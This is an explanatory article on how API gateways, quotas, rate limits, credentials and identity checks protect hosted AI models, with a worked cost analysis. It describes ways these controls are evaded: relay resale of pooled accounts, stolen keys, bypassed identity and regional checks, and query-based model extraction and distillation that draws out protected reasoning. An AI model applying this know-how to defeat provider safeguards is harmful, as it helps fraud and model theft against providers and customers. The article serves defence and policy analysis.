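# Quotas, routing limits and credential management as security controls for hosted AI models

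## How a request reaches a hosted model, and what a gateway can control

A hosted AI model runs on servers controlled by the company that offers it, and customers never receive a copy of the model. Their programs send text over the internet to an application programming interface (API), a published set of addresses and message formats, and receive the model's answer the same way. Companies usually charge by the token, the unit of text (often part of a word) that a model processes and generates.

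Requests from a customer's program pass through a service called a gateway before they reach the model. The gateway works out who is calling, how much that caller may use and which models the caller may reach, and it records the call. Vendors often sell these checks as a way to keep costs down, but they are also security controls against people who misuse a model, spend money through somebody else's account or try to copy the model. The provider that hosts the model runs a gateway in front of its own servers. Many customer organisations run another, which collects requests from their staff and software and passes them on to one or more providers.

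### The path of one request

Suppose an insurance company runs its own gateway and has written an application that summarises claim letters. The application sends a message containing the letter, an instruction, the name of the model it needs and a credential, which is a secret or signed access token that proves who is calling. The credential is usually an API key, a long-lived secret string that works for anyone who holds it. This application holds a virtual key, which the gateway issued to stand in for the provider's key, and never receives the provider's key itself.

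The gateway first authenticates the request by looking up the key to identify its owner. In any-llm-gateway, an open-source product from Mozilla.ai, each virtual key belongs to a user, and an administrator can set an expiry date or revoke the key at any time, according to *Control LLM Spend and Access with any-llm-gateway*.

The gateway next checks whether the key permits the request. Workato's *Model Gateway* describes a commercial product in which each access key is valid for one or more routes, and each route leads to a provider and a model. A key made for the letter summariser can be limited to the model the summariser needs, so that requests for anything else fail. The product can also reject requests from outside a given range of internet (IP) addresses.

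The gateway then checks the caller's usage against its quota, the limit on how much one caller may use. Redpanda's *AI Gateway Architecture*, which documents another commercial gateway, describes two checks at this step: a rate limit, which is a quota over a short period such as a minute, and a spending limit. If a request fails either check, the gateway immediately returns an error and doesn't forward the request to the provider, so the provider doesn't charge the insurer for it.

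When a request passes, the gateway routes it to a provider and model, or to a fallback if the usual destination is down. Some gateways choose based on the request's content. The gateway described in Cloudflare's *Features* has an automatic router that looks for the most economical model able to handle each request. The gateway can also answer a repeated request with a stored copy of the earlier answer, without sending anything to the provider.

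If the gateway forwards the request, it attaches the provider's key, and the provider's gateway then goes through much the same steps. It authenticates the insurer's account, checks that the account may use the requested model, counts the request against the account's limits and chooses where to run it. Permission can depend on vetting. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access scheme, for example, approved customers may use certain models for cybersecurity work. Routing can also serve as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated classifiers that check for signs of suspicious cyber activity and divert high-risk traffic to a less cyber-capable model, listed there as GPT-5.2.

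The model's answer travels back through both gateways to the application, and each gateway can record the call. Redpanda logs the tokens, cost, delay and outcome of every request, along with the full text of prompts and answers.

Network engineers have long divided this work into authentication (who is calling), authorisation (what the caller may do) and accounting (what the caller has used). Quotas involve both authorisation and accounting, because a gateway can refuse a caller for using too much only if it tracks usage.

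### What each operator sees

The provider identifies the caller as the insurer, or perhaps as a single API key that serves nine hundred clerks, while the insurer can know which clerk sent the request. Cloudflare lets customers tag each request with a user or a team, but a provider sees those tags only if the customer passes them on. The provider also does not see requests that the customer's gateway refused or answered from a stored copy.

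The provider can, however, compare the insurer with all its other customers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributed three copying campaigns to Chinese AI companies by correlating IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In the campaign it attributed to DeepSeek, it also noticed that separate accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. A customer gateway could hardly have detected these patterns, because it handles only one organisation's traffic. The attributions are Anthropic's own, though it reports that industry partners corroborated some of them.

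Intermediaries make it harder for a provider to see who is using its models. The joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes third-party aggregators that automatically obscure information about their users, and a grey market of relays, which resell access by forwarding strangers' requests through accounts they control. A provider also cannot see what its callers do elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in an operation. The three US agencies therefore want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to share what they know.

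The insurer's gateway records only the requests that pass through it, so if a thief copies the provider's key out of the gateway and calls the provider directly, those calls won't appear in the insurer's log. The insurer may learn of the theft from the bill. A thief could also steal the log, which may contain secrets. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the developers of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, found that a coding assistant sometimes put a user's access token in a response, and that a gateway that logs responses will then store the token.

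### Four different harms

It matters which harm a control is supposed to prevent, because a check that works well against one may do nothing about another.

A paying customer may misuse the model. OpenAI reports that it banned a ChatGPT account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement after the account's activity revealed covert influence operations. Authentication and quotas do little to stop such a customer, who has a valid credential and may use the model no more than an ordinary office worker does. The operator has to rely on restricting which models the account can reach and on monitoring what the account does.

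Stolen access is a separate problem because the account holder has done nothing wrong, and the operator wants to shut out the thief while keeping the customer. Thieves can act quickly. In October 2026, attackers slipped credential-stealing code into a release of LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, they were testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to find which AI models each account could reach (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

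The victim of such a theft may also have to pay for it. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes a flaw, since repaired, that would have let any user of a vulnerable gateway capture the organisation's provider keys and spend on its accounts. A spending limit caps this loss even before anyone notices the theft. However, it only covers requests that pass through it, so a budget in the customer's gateway can't limit spending by someone who uses a stolen provider key outside the gateway.

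Model theft, finally, falls on the provider. The phrase covers two quite different acts.

### Taking the weights, and copying through queries

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they hold nearly everything that training produced. A gateway cannot control a model that someone runs from stolen weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, pointed out that a thief who has them needs only enough computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, to use the model without restriction or monitoring.

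Customers never encounter most of the defences RAND recommends. These include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reducing the number of staff with access to the weights, and running programmes against insider threats. For the longer term, RAND suggests physically limiting the bandwidth between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world, which makes sense for files that run to terabytes. The one recommendation that applies to the gateway is to harden the interfaces through which people use a model, so that the weights cannot leak through them. RAND's study excluded misuse of legitimate APIs.

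Copying through queries leaves the files where they are. The general name for it is model extraction, which means any attempt to copy a model's behaviour or its parameters by querying it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little it could take with the small models of the time. One of their targets was logistic regression, a model that takes a list of *d* numbers, **x**, and returns a probability:

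$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta)}}$$

The secrets are the *d* weights in **w** and the constant β. An attacker who knows **x** and receives *p* can undo the exponential:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta$$

Every query therefore yields one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for the entire model. The researchers trained a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service to stand in for a victim's, then extracted an exact equivalent with 650 queries in 70 seconds. When models returned only the predicted category, without probabilities, the attacks needed up to a hundred times as many queries but still matched the targets on more than 99% of possible inputs for several kinds of model.

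Large language models are far larger and return text, but queries can still expose some of their weights. Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the weights of production language models in 2024 using carefully designed queries, in work that *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) discusses. This is a border case because the queries yield actual weights. The campaigns that worry providers today aim to copy a model's behaviour through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

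Distillation is an ordinary technique, but providers object when somebody uses it against their terms. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces it to Rich Caruana and his team in 2006 and to Geoffrey Hinton and others in 2015. In 2019 researchers at the AI company Hugging Face used it to make a version of a Google language model that was 40% smaller and kept 97% of the performance. In October 2024 OpenAI was still encouraging developers to distil its leading models through its own API.

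Researchers distinguish distillation from extraction in different ways. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) can be read as treating distillation as a special case of extraction aimed at functionality.

On that view, the two differ only in what is available to the copier. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes them because developers usually distil models on purpose and for good reasons, though it notes that many providers prohibit distillation in their terms of service. For a gateway, the distinction depends on those terms, because the requests look alike. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but variations on it that arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts point to a copying campaign.

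This kind of copying doesn't require a break-in. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the operators manipulated their exchanges with the model to get at its protected reasoning, which the model produces before answering and OpenAI withholds from users. They broke no encryption and compromised no database. *PRADA* (2018) had already pointed out that a model secured against physical theft can still be open to extraction, because its API has to stay open for customers. Quotas, routing limits and credentials therefore apply mainly to copying through queries, where the copier has to keep sending requests.

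Providers give both safety and commercial reasons for caring about adversarial distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argues that a student model can pick up the teacher's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity without the safeguards that govern their use. It is harder to establish how much any given campaign achieved, and Techzine cautions that even a very large one may not have succeeded.

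Gateway checks are only part of the defence. OpenAI combines API-level protections with model training, classifiers and investigations, and the three US agencies advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect malicious distillation. Watermarks and fingerprints can provide evidence of copying afterwards but, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out, they do not detect it as it happens. It is still hard to say which defences work best. Earlier evaluations used such different models, budgets and assumptions about access that their results were hard to compare, so Liu (2026) built a benchmark of six attacks and ten defences in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*

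### The case for control at the gateway

The argument for relying on these controls needs six premises.

1. **All requests pass through the gateway.** A check can stop only what reaches it. For the provider this means that there is no other way to the model. For the insurer it means that no employee uses a private account for company work and that no provider key is in use outside the gateway.

2. **The gateway knows who is calling.** The caller might be a key, an account, an organisation or a person, and these can come apart. A limit on a caller restrains somebody only if the gateway has identified the party that is actually behind the requests.

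3. **Harm needs volume or reach.** To do serious damage, an abuser has to use a great deal of the model or get at something that most callers cannot, such as a more capable model or a restricted function. Quotas deal with volume. Routing scope, the set of models, providers, regions and functions that a credential may reach, deals with the rest.

4. **New callers are costly to create.** If each account may make *q* requests a day, someone with *N* accounts may make *N* × *q*. The quota fixes *q*. Only the trouble and expense of opening accounts holds down *N*.

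5. **Credentials stay with their owners.** An API key works for whoever holds it, so the gateway's knowledge of its callers is only as good as the care that people take of their keys, and the speed with which an operator withdraws the ones that get out.

6. **Records allow detection and response.** The records have to contain enough to show misuse and to lead back to someone. A person or a program has to examine them, and the operator has to act while acting still makes a difference.

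If all six premises hold, an operator can limit the damage that any one party does through a hosted model, and can find and cut off those who get past the limits. But the controls depend on different premises. A provider's spending limit on the insurer's account protects the insurer's budget even after a key has leaked. A quota meant to prevent copying is more fragile, because a copier can defeat it with cheap accounts even if every key is safe and every count is accurate. Quotas and routing limits do little to stop a paying customer from asking a few harmful questions of a model that the account is allowed to use. Security then depends almost entirely on the records and on what the model refuses to do.

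## Who the caller is: keys, accounts, organisations and people

A gateway must identify the caller before it can apply a quota or a routing limit, and it can do so at four levels. The key is the secret sent with the request. The account is the registration under which a customer created the key and pays the bill. The organisation is the company or other legal body behind the account, and it may hold several accounts. The end user is the person who typed the prompt. Providers' terms don't match these levels exactly. For example, OpenAI calls an API account an organisation, and Google groups keys into projects.

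Suppose the insurance company also puts a chat assistant on its website for 40,000 policyholders, and one of them asks it how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The provider receives one request, which looks different at each level.

| Level | What the provider sees | Who loses access if the provider blocks at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Key | The assistant's key, which also carries thousands of ordinary questions about claims | Everyone who uses the assistant |
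| Account | A paying account that also runs the letter summariser | The policyholders, and the clerks who use the summariser |
| Organisation | A registered insurer, perhaps with several accounts | The whole company |
| End user | A code that stands for one policyholder, if the insurer sends one | One policyholder |

Without that code, the provider has to act against the insurer. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains how this works for GPT-5. Classifiers sort requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high-risk range gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. The insurer could therefore lose its assistant because of a few persistent policyholders. Aggregators have the same problem. OpenRouter's *User tracking* warns customers that requests without an end-user identifier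 share one identity upstream, so a block that one person triggers can affect the whole account.

### How a provider ties a key to somebody

The simplest checks are on phone numbers and payment details. To register, Anthropic requires a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address, according to Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who investigated resold access to Claude for the publication ChinaTalk. These checks show that somebody controls the number and the card, but not who will use the account. Providers may also trust customers more because of how they pay. In September 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, Google logged prompts to look for abuse only when a customer had no invoiced billing account.

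Some rules depend on knowing who owns an organisation, which a card number won't reveal. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve any company that is more than half owned by firms headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the company itself operates.

Anthropic began checking identity documents in April 2026. Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a person may have to photograph a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie. Scans, screenshots and digital IDs don't count. Someone who verifies an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona Identities, a contractor, runs the check and keeps the images. Anthropic does not ask everyone for verification, but it may do so when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, during a routine integrity check,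 or for other safety and compliance reasons. Gadget Review reports that a privacy policy update, effective 8 July 2026, formalised the scheme for the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that use its API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that one identity document could then verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now allows each person to verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who attempts more may lose access. OpenAI may check a business's application against official registration or tax records. Nobody can manually override a result. However, a customer that fails keeps the access it already had, so the check protects particular models and features rather than the whole API.

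Google's published rules for developers rely more on terms and monitoring. As of April 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* limited the API to adults in supported regions who used it for professional or business purposes. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of API traffic and manual review of projects that consistently look suspicious. Google has stricter rules for the most capable models sold through its cloud, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's Astra. Under these rules, authorised Google Cloud employees may read flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them, and a customer who doesn't deal with the problem may lose access. If the insurer bought Claude this way, Google would contact the insurer about the bacterium, and the insurer would have to find the policyholder.

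### Identifiers that the customer passes on

The insurer can help by attaching a code for each policyholder to every request from that person. It makes the code by running the person's email address or internal user number through a hash function, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same string and is hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing so that OpenAI receives no identifying information, and suggests a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. Anthropic's software has a similar field. According to its instructions, reproduced in Supermodel Tools' *metadata_param.py*, developers should leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers, and Anthropic may use the value to help detect abuse.

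When a request carries a user's identifier, OpenAI can respond to that one person. It may first hold back the answer while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier, and every later GPT-5 request that carries it fails. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a policyholder whom the classifiers misjudge would need the insurer's help to regain access.

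The scheme has gaps. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them, and in August 2025 Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* described passing them on as optional for customers. A blocked policyholder can return with a new email address unless the insurer prevents it, as OpenAI asks its customers to do. A blocked visitor who isn't logged in may need only a new session to return.

The larger weakness is that the provider has to trust the customer about whom each code represents. A relay that resells access could attach a new code to every request or use one code for a thousand people. End-user identifiers therefore help an honest customer separate its users but give the provider almost no protection against a dishonest one.

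The insurer's own checks on its users therefore also matter. OpenAI advises customers to make users register and log in, and says that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. Anthropic currently advises customers to store an ID with each API call so that they can find a specific violation in their own systems.

### The relay market

Relays are the hardest case for all these checks, because the account holder is real enough to pass them but someone else is using the model. Three investigations published in 2026 describe the relay trade, each using a different kind of evidence.

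Qian describes a supply chain in which most participants handle only one or two steps. Account merchants register accounts in bulk or buy them. Other businesses supply phone numbers, foreign payment cards and, where necessary, identity documents and faces. The relay pools the accounts, takes payment through Chinese payment apps and replaces accounts as Anthropic closes them. Its customers include individual programmers, companies, application builders and smaller resellers. Qian argues that when Anthropic shuts down one relay, another can start within hours because the suppliers and customers remain.

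Relays usually charge 1 RMB for $1 worth of tokens, about 14 cents on the dollar. Chinese developers explain such prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning that the relay makes money from the same customer in three ways.

The relay buys access below the list price by collecting free credits, buying unused allowances, exploiting educational and corporate discounts, or splitting a $200 monthly subscription among several people. Some accounts run on stolen cards, though Qian could not establish how many. The relay may also send a request to a cheaper model and label the answer as the expensive one. Qian cites an audit of 17 relays by CISPA, a German security research centre, in which resold "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, against 83.82% for the official service. *Dark Token Economy*, by SOCRadar, a security company that sells monitoring of criminal markets, says the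 audit found swapped models in nearly half of all calls. The relay can also keep its customers' prompts and answers and sell them, including to people who want to train other models.

The evidence for log sales is the weakest. Qian worked from informal conversations, public discussions and desk research, and she says that nobody has verified whether relays systematically harvest and sell logs. Datasets of Claude's reasoning of unclear origin circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but that doesn't establish that they came from relays. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article about Qian's findings, describes them as based largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

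Vectoral's *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, an investigation by Matt Lenhard, draws on the relay market's own websites. Lenhard found price-comparison sites, affiliate programmes and a directory that runs a daily lottery for API keys. The ten busiest relays he tracks together receive 3.6 million visits a month. That figure suggests a large market but doesn't measure customers, since one person may visit every day and many visitors may only compare prices. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, says Lenhard's main source was a Chinese-language forum thread.

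Lenhard misconverts the price of a package that offered $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 RMB. He gives it as roughly $0.13 of usage per $1 spent, but 425 divided by 3,333 is 0.13 RMB, not dollars, per dollar of usage. At about 7 RMB to the dollar, the buyer would pay less than 2 cents for a dollar's worth of Claude. This is a single listing, far below the prices the other investigators report, and it might reflect stolen cards, swapped models or a seller who never delivers.

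Okta, which sells login and identity software, examined smaller services aimed mainly at English speakers. One, called Poison Claude, openly says that it pools accounts with free cloud credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new customers, and charges 5–15% of the official price per token. A status page that its operators had left exposed listed 881 users, 872 of them active. These counts are better evidence than an advertisement, but they are still the operators' own numbers. A second service attributed its discounts to credits for start-up companies, which can reach $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic. An example response on its website carried a label typical of Claude when it runs on Google's cloud, but the label did not appear when Okta tested the service. Both services are small, and Okta believes the trade is much larger among Chinese-language services.

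Okta also found more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video company's free trial, from 251 IP addresses. The period is unclear. Okta's technical article dates the attempts from June 2023 to July 2026, which would average fewer than a hundred a day, but Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* says the company's data covers one month of this year, which would mean about 3,500 a day. Okta does not say how many attempts succeeded in creating an account.

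### What a new caller costs

A quota limits someone only if opening another account is expensive. Accounts that require at most a phone number appear to be cheap. *Account Farmers and Sellers*, a survey by the internet security company DomainTools, found a marketplace that listed verified email and social media accounts for $2.10 to $40. These are not accounts with AI providers, but suppliers can use the same skills to open those. Document checks should cost more to defeat. Qian's closest comparison is Worldcoin, which registers people by scanning their irises. Dealers sold Worldcoin scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30.

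| Offer | Listed price | Share of official price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude tokens from Chinese relays | 1 RMB per $1 of usage | About 14% | Conversations and public discussion, reported by Qian |
| Claude tokens from Poison Claude | Varies by model | 5–15% | The seller's website, examined by Okta |
| Package of Anthropic credit | 425 RMB for $3,333 | Under 2% | One listing, reported by Vectoral |
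| Verified email or social media account | $2.10–$40 | Not applicable | One marketplace, surveyed by DomainTools |
| Worldcoin iris scan | Under $30 | Not applicable | An earlier black market, cited by Qian |

Okta also found a seller asking $40 for a ready-made account with the video company. He had a history of defrauding customers and his promises about the account were false, so his price is weak evidence of what a working account costs.

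Whether a relay can afford to lose accounts depends on how long each one lasts. If an account costs *c*, allows usage with an official value of *v* per day, and the relay resells that usage at a fraction *r* of the official price, the account pays for itself after

$$t = \frac{c}{r\,v}$$

days. For a subscription, *v* can be large. A participant in the online discussion *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* guessed that someone who fully uses Anthropic's largest subscription gets over ten times its price in API usage. Take $2,000 of usage from a $200 monthly plan, or about $67 a day, all of it resold at 14%. The relay earns about $9.30 a day and recovers its $200 in about 21 days. If it also has to pay $30 for somebody's face and passport, it needs about 25.

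These inputs are rough, but they suggest that the price of a rented identity matters less than how quickly the provider closes the account. If Anthropic closed such accounts within a week, the relay would lose most of what it spent, with or without the identity check. Stolen cards and free credits change the calculation because they push *c* towards zero. A $5 credit resold at 14% of its face value brings in 70 cents, which wouldn't cover a $2.10 account, whereas a $100 credit brings in $14. Providers and cloud companies can therefore make new accounts less attractive to resellers by giving away less credit, without checking anyone's identity.

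The advertised prices somewhat exaggerate how cheap access is. A customer who pays 14% of Claude's price but receives a weaker model half the time gets a smaller discount than advertised. Qian adds that relays which keep switching accounts lose the provider's discount for text it has recently processed, so their customers repeatedly pay full price for the same context.

So the premise that new callers are costly looks false for accounts that require only a phone and a card. There is much less evidence on document checks. Neither Qian nor Okta gives a price for an account that has passed Anthropic's selfie check, and an iris scan for a cryptocurrency project is only loosely comparable. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person could matter more than any fee, because a relay that wants a hundred verified accounts has to find a hundred people and can't use them again after a ban.

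Resale prices did not obviously rise after Anthropic introduced its check. In July 2026 Poison Claude was still charging 5–15%. But its price is a poor test of the check, since its supply seems to have come from Amazon accounts, which Amazon vets. The check was also selective. Qian says she still used Claude from mainland China, through a connection in Singapore, without triggering it.

Okta recommends a different barrier, which is for AI providers to require a passkey at sign-up. A passkey is a login credential that the user's device creates and unlocks, usually with a fingerprint or face scan. Okta, which sells the technology, argues that automated attackers cannot produce passkeys in bulk. It has not yet seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracks, though attackers may just not have needed them. Some password managers store passkeys in software, which weakens Okta's claim that every passkey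 is bound to a piece of hardware. A passkey also doesn't identify the device's owner, so requiring one would slow down bots but wouldn't hinder a relay that pays people to open accounts by hand.

### Objections to stricter checks

Many users don't want to show a passport to use a chatbot. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that Anthropic's announcement had made some of them worry about what might happen to their data. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that the company had not specified which uses would trigger a check, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the intrusion is proportionate. Anthropic says that it asks for the minimum, does not train models on the data and limits by contract what Persona may do with it. Even if both companies honour these commitments,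 a store of passports and faces will still attract thieves. Using a relay to avoid the check also puts privacy at risk, because the relay's operator can read every prompt.

Identity checks also make regional bans easier to enforce, and those bans affect many people who intend no harm. For *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, WIRED spoke to academics and engineers in China who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* argues that restrictions can hurt legitimate developers while failing to stop determined people, though it also condemns using fraud to get around them. Providers defend the bans by citing national security and the copying of their models. The dispute is mostly about where the models should be sold. A provider could verify identities without excluding any country, but it would find a regional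 ban difficult to enforce without some check on who its customers are.

Identity verification places a burden on small developers that larger companies hardly notice. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a business owner had verified a personal account and then could not verify the company account, which needed the newest models. The owner was told to use another ID or wait 90 days. A sole owner would have to use somebody else's ID, so the rule pushed an honest customer towards a mild version of what relays do. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user complained of passing the document check but still being refused, with no explanation or chance to retry. OpenAI says customers who fail can keep their existing access. That helps a company whose product runs on an older model, but not one that needs a model requiring verification.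 A clear explanation and a working appeal would remove much of the burden with little loss of security.

Qian objects that determined users will defeat the checks anyway, and that poor people will be harmed as a result. She reports that agents recruit people in lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to complete verification in person. The face and passport used to open a Claude account could later be used to open a fraudulent bank account, and the recruit would face the consequences. This harm is a serious reason for caution, although Qian's evidence for the recruitment comes from informal conversations and desk research. The same evidence gives weaker support to the claim that checks don't work, because the existence of a way round a check does not show how many people use it. A control that slows relays down or makes them pay more still does some good. Measuring the effect would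 require prices for verified and unverified accounts from before and after April 2026.

Lenhard expects stricter checks by providers to push the abuse onto companies that build products on their models. If a support chatbot doesn't strictly limit what it will answer, a relay can forward its customers' requests through it and use the underlying model for free. If a relay did this to the insurer's assistant, the provider would see only a verified insurer with a valid key and a growing bill. Willison writes that the relay market has made him more cautious about putting his own applications online. He wants providers to offer strict spending caps on each key, so that an application stops working as soon as it reaches his limit.

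## Quotas: what is counted and how a limit is enforced

The spending cap that Willison wants on each key is a quota counted in money. Gateways also count requests, tokens and calls in progress. The choice of unit matters because a caller can stay well under a limit on one while using an enormous amount of another.

### What a gateway can count

A request limit is the easiest to run, since the gateway only adds one to a counter for each call, but calls vary greatly in size. Suppose one of the insurance company's clerks asks a model to categorise a short letter, which takes 200 input tokens (the text the model reads) and 20 output tokens (the text it writes). A colleague submits the papers of an entire lawsuit, 500,000 tokens, and asks for a 50,000-token analysis. Both figures are 2,500 times larger, so at flat prices per token the second call costs 2,500 times as much. A limit of 60 requests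 a minute would allow 13,200 tokens a minute in calls of the first size and 33 million in calls of the second.

Providers therefore limit tokens as well. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate limits for each group of models on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. At the lowest standard tier, a customer may send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests a minute, with 2,000,000 input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. A customer who made all 4,000 requests could average only 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens per request, so the token limits take effect first for anything longer than a brief exchange. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a similar system, in which the customer has to stop at whichever limit it reaches first. OpenAI also sets daily limits and separate limits for images and audio.

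A caller can still process more tokens than its limit suggests. Anthropic's input limits don't count text that the model reads from a cache of recently processed text. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of its input comes from the cache. The limits also apply separately to ten groups of models. A customer at the lowest tier that used all ten at once could generate 3.4 million output tokens a minute, although no single group allows more than 400,000.

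A budget in money adds all of this up in one unit and measures what the account holder stands to lose. But a customer's gateway typically multiplies its token counts by a price list, so an outdated list makes the budget wrong. Cloudflare lets customers replace its standard prices with the rates they have negotiated.

The remaining unit is the number of calls in progress at once. On average, this equals the arrival rate multiplied by how long each call takes, so 60 calls a minute that take two minutes each will keep 120 running. Limiting that number protects the servers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists a general ceiling on simultaneous calls among its standard limits, but both restrict the queue for batch jobs, which are groups of requests that don't need an immediate answer. Anthropic counts the requests in the queue, while OpenAI counts the input tokens in queued requests.

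### Counting over time

A rate limit needs a rule for when old usage stops counting. With a fixed window, the gateway resets its request count to zero at the start of each clock minute. If the limit is 60 requests per minute, a caller can send 60 in the last half-second of one minute and 60 more in the first half-second of the next, and the gateway will accept all 120 within one second. A caller can't exceed double the limit in any one-minute period, because such a period overlaps at most two clock minutes.

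A sliding window prevents the doubling. The gateway stores the time of every request and, when a new one arrives, counts how many came in the previous 60 seconds. Storing these times takes a lot of memory for busy callers, so a gateway may estimate the count from two fixed windows instead. If a caller made 40 requests in the previous clock minute and 20 in the first 15 seconds of this one, the gateway counts three-quarters of the 40, as if they were evenly spread, and estimates 20 + 0.75 × 40 = 50. If the caller sent all 40 at the end of the minute, the true count is 60. Cloudflare offers both fixed and sliding windows.

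Anthropic uses an algorithm called a token bucket. The tokens in that name are permits and have nothing to do with units of text. The bucket holds at most *B* permits, and the gateway adds *r* permits a second until it is full. Each request uses up one permit (or, when the limit counts text, one for each token of text), and the gateway refuses requests when there are too few permits left. A caller begins any period with at most *B* permits and gains at most *rt* over the next *t* seconds. The number of requests admitted in that time, *A*(*t*), therefore cannot exceed

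$$A(t) \le B + rt$$

If a bucket holds 60 permits and refills at one a second, a caller can send at most 61 requests in a second, 120 in a minute and 3,660 in an hour. A bucket that holds a full minute's allowance therefore lets a caller send twice that allowance in a minute, as a fixed window does. The operator can prevent this by making the bucket smaller.

| Rule for a limit of 60 a minute | Most requests in any second | In any minute | In any hour |
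|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 120 | 120 | 3,660 |
| Exact sliding window | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Bucket with capacity 60 | 61 | 120 | 3,660 |
| Bucket with capacity 1 | 2 | 61 | 3,601 |

Anthropic's documentation doesn't make clear how large its buckets are. Anthropic warns that it might enforce 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which suggests a very small bucket. But it also describes capacity as refilling up to the customer's maximum limit, which suggests a large one.

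These differences matter to an operator whose servers could fail under a sudden burst, but they hardly matter against patient misuse, because the four rules allow almost the same amount over an hour. At 400,000 output tokens a minute, a customer could generate 17.28 billion in 30 days, which would cost $432,000 at $25 per million tokens. But Anthropic's lowest standard tier also caps spending at $500 a month. At the same price, a customer running at the full rate would reach that cap in 50 minutes, so the cap, not the rate limit, determines how much the customer can use in a month.

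Providers also restrict how fast usage can grow. Anthropic takes a customer's highest recent usage per minute, adds a fixed step and refuses requests beyond that, even when the customer is well below the ordinary rate limit. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, getting to 10 million takes six increases, or 90 minutes. Such limits could slow someone who takes over a quiet account and immediately tries to use its full quota. They wouldn't stop a small theft, because Anthropic's limit never falls below a certain starting amount, and it doesn't apply to batch jobs.

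### Why language models are hard to meter

When a request arrives, the gateway can estimate the size of the input from the length of the text, but it can't measure the length of the answer because the model hasn't written it yet.

The cautious solution is to reserve the largest amount that the request could use and refund whatever is left over. Suppose that the quota is *Q* tokens, that the caller has already used *U*, and that the gateway is holding reservations of *R* for calls in progress. A new request comes with a maximum output length of *m*. The gateway admits it only if

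$$U + R + m \le Q$$

When the call ends after *a* output tokens, the gateway subtracts *m* from the reservations and adds *a* to the amount used. Since *a* is never larger than *m*, the caller can't exceed the quota. (A full version also reserves the input, and the same method works for money.)

Reservation can waste much of a quota. If the quota is 100,000 tokens and every request has a maximum of 8,000, the gateway can run only 12 calls at once and must refuse the thirteenth. If the 12 answers are only 500 tokens each, the gateway has refused a call even though the caller used just 6% of its quota.

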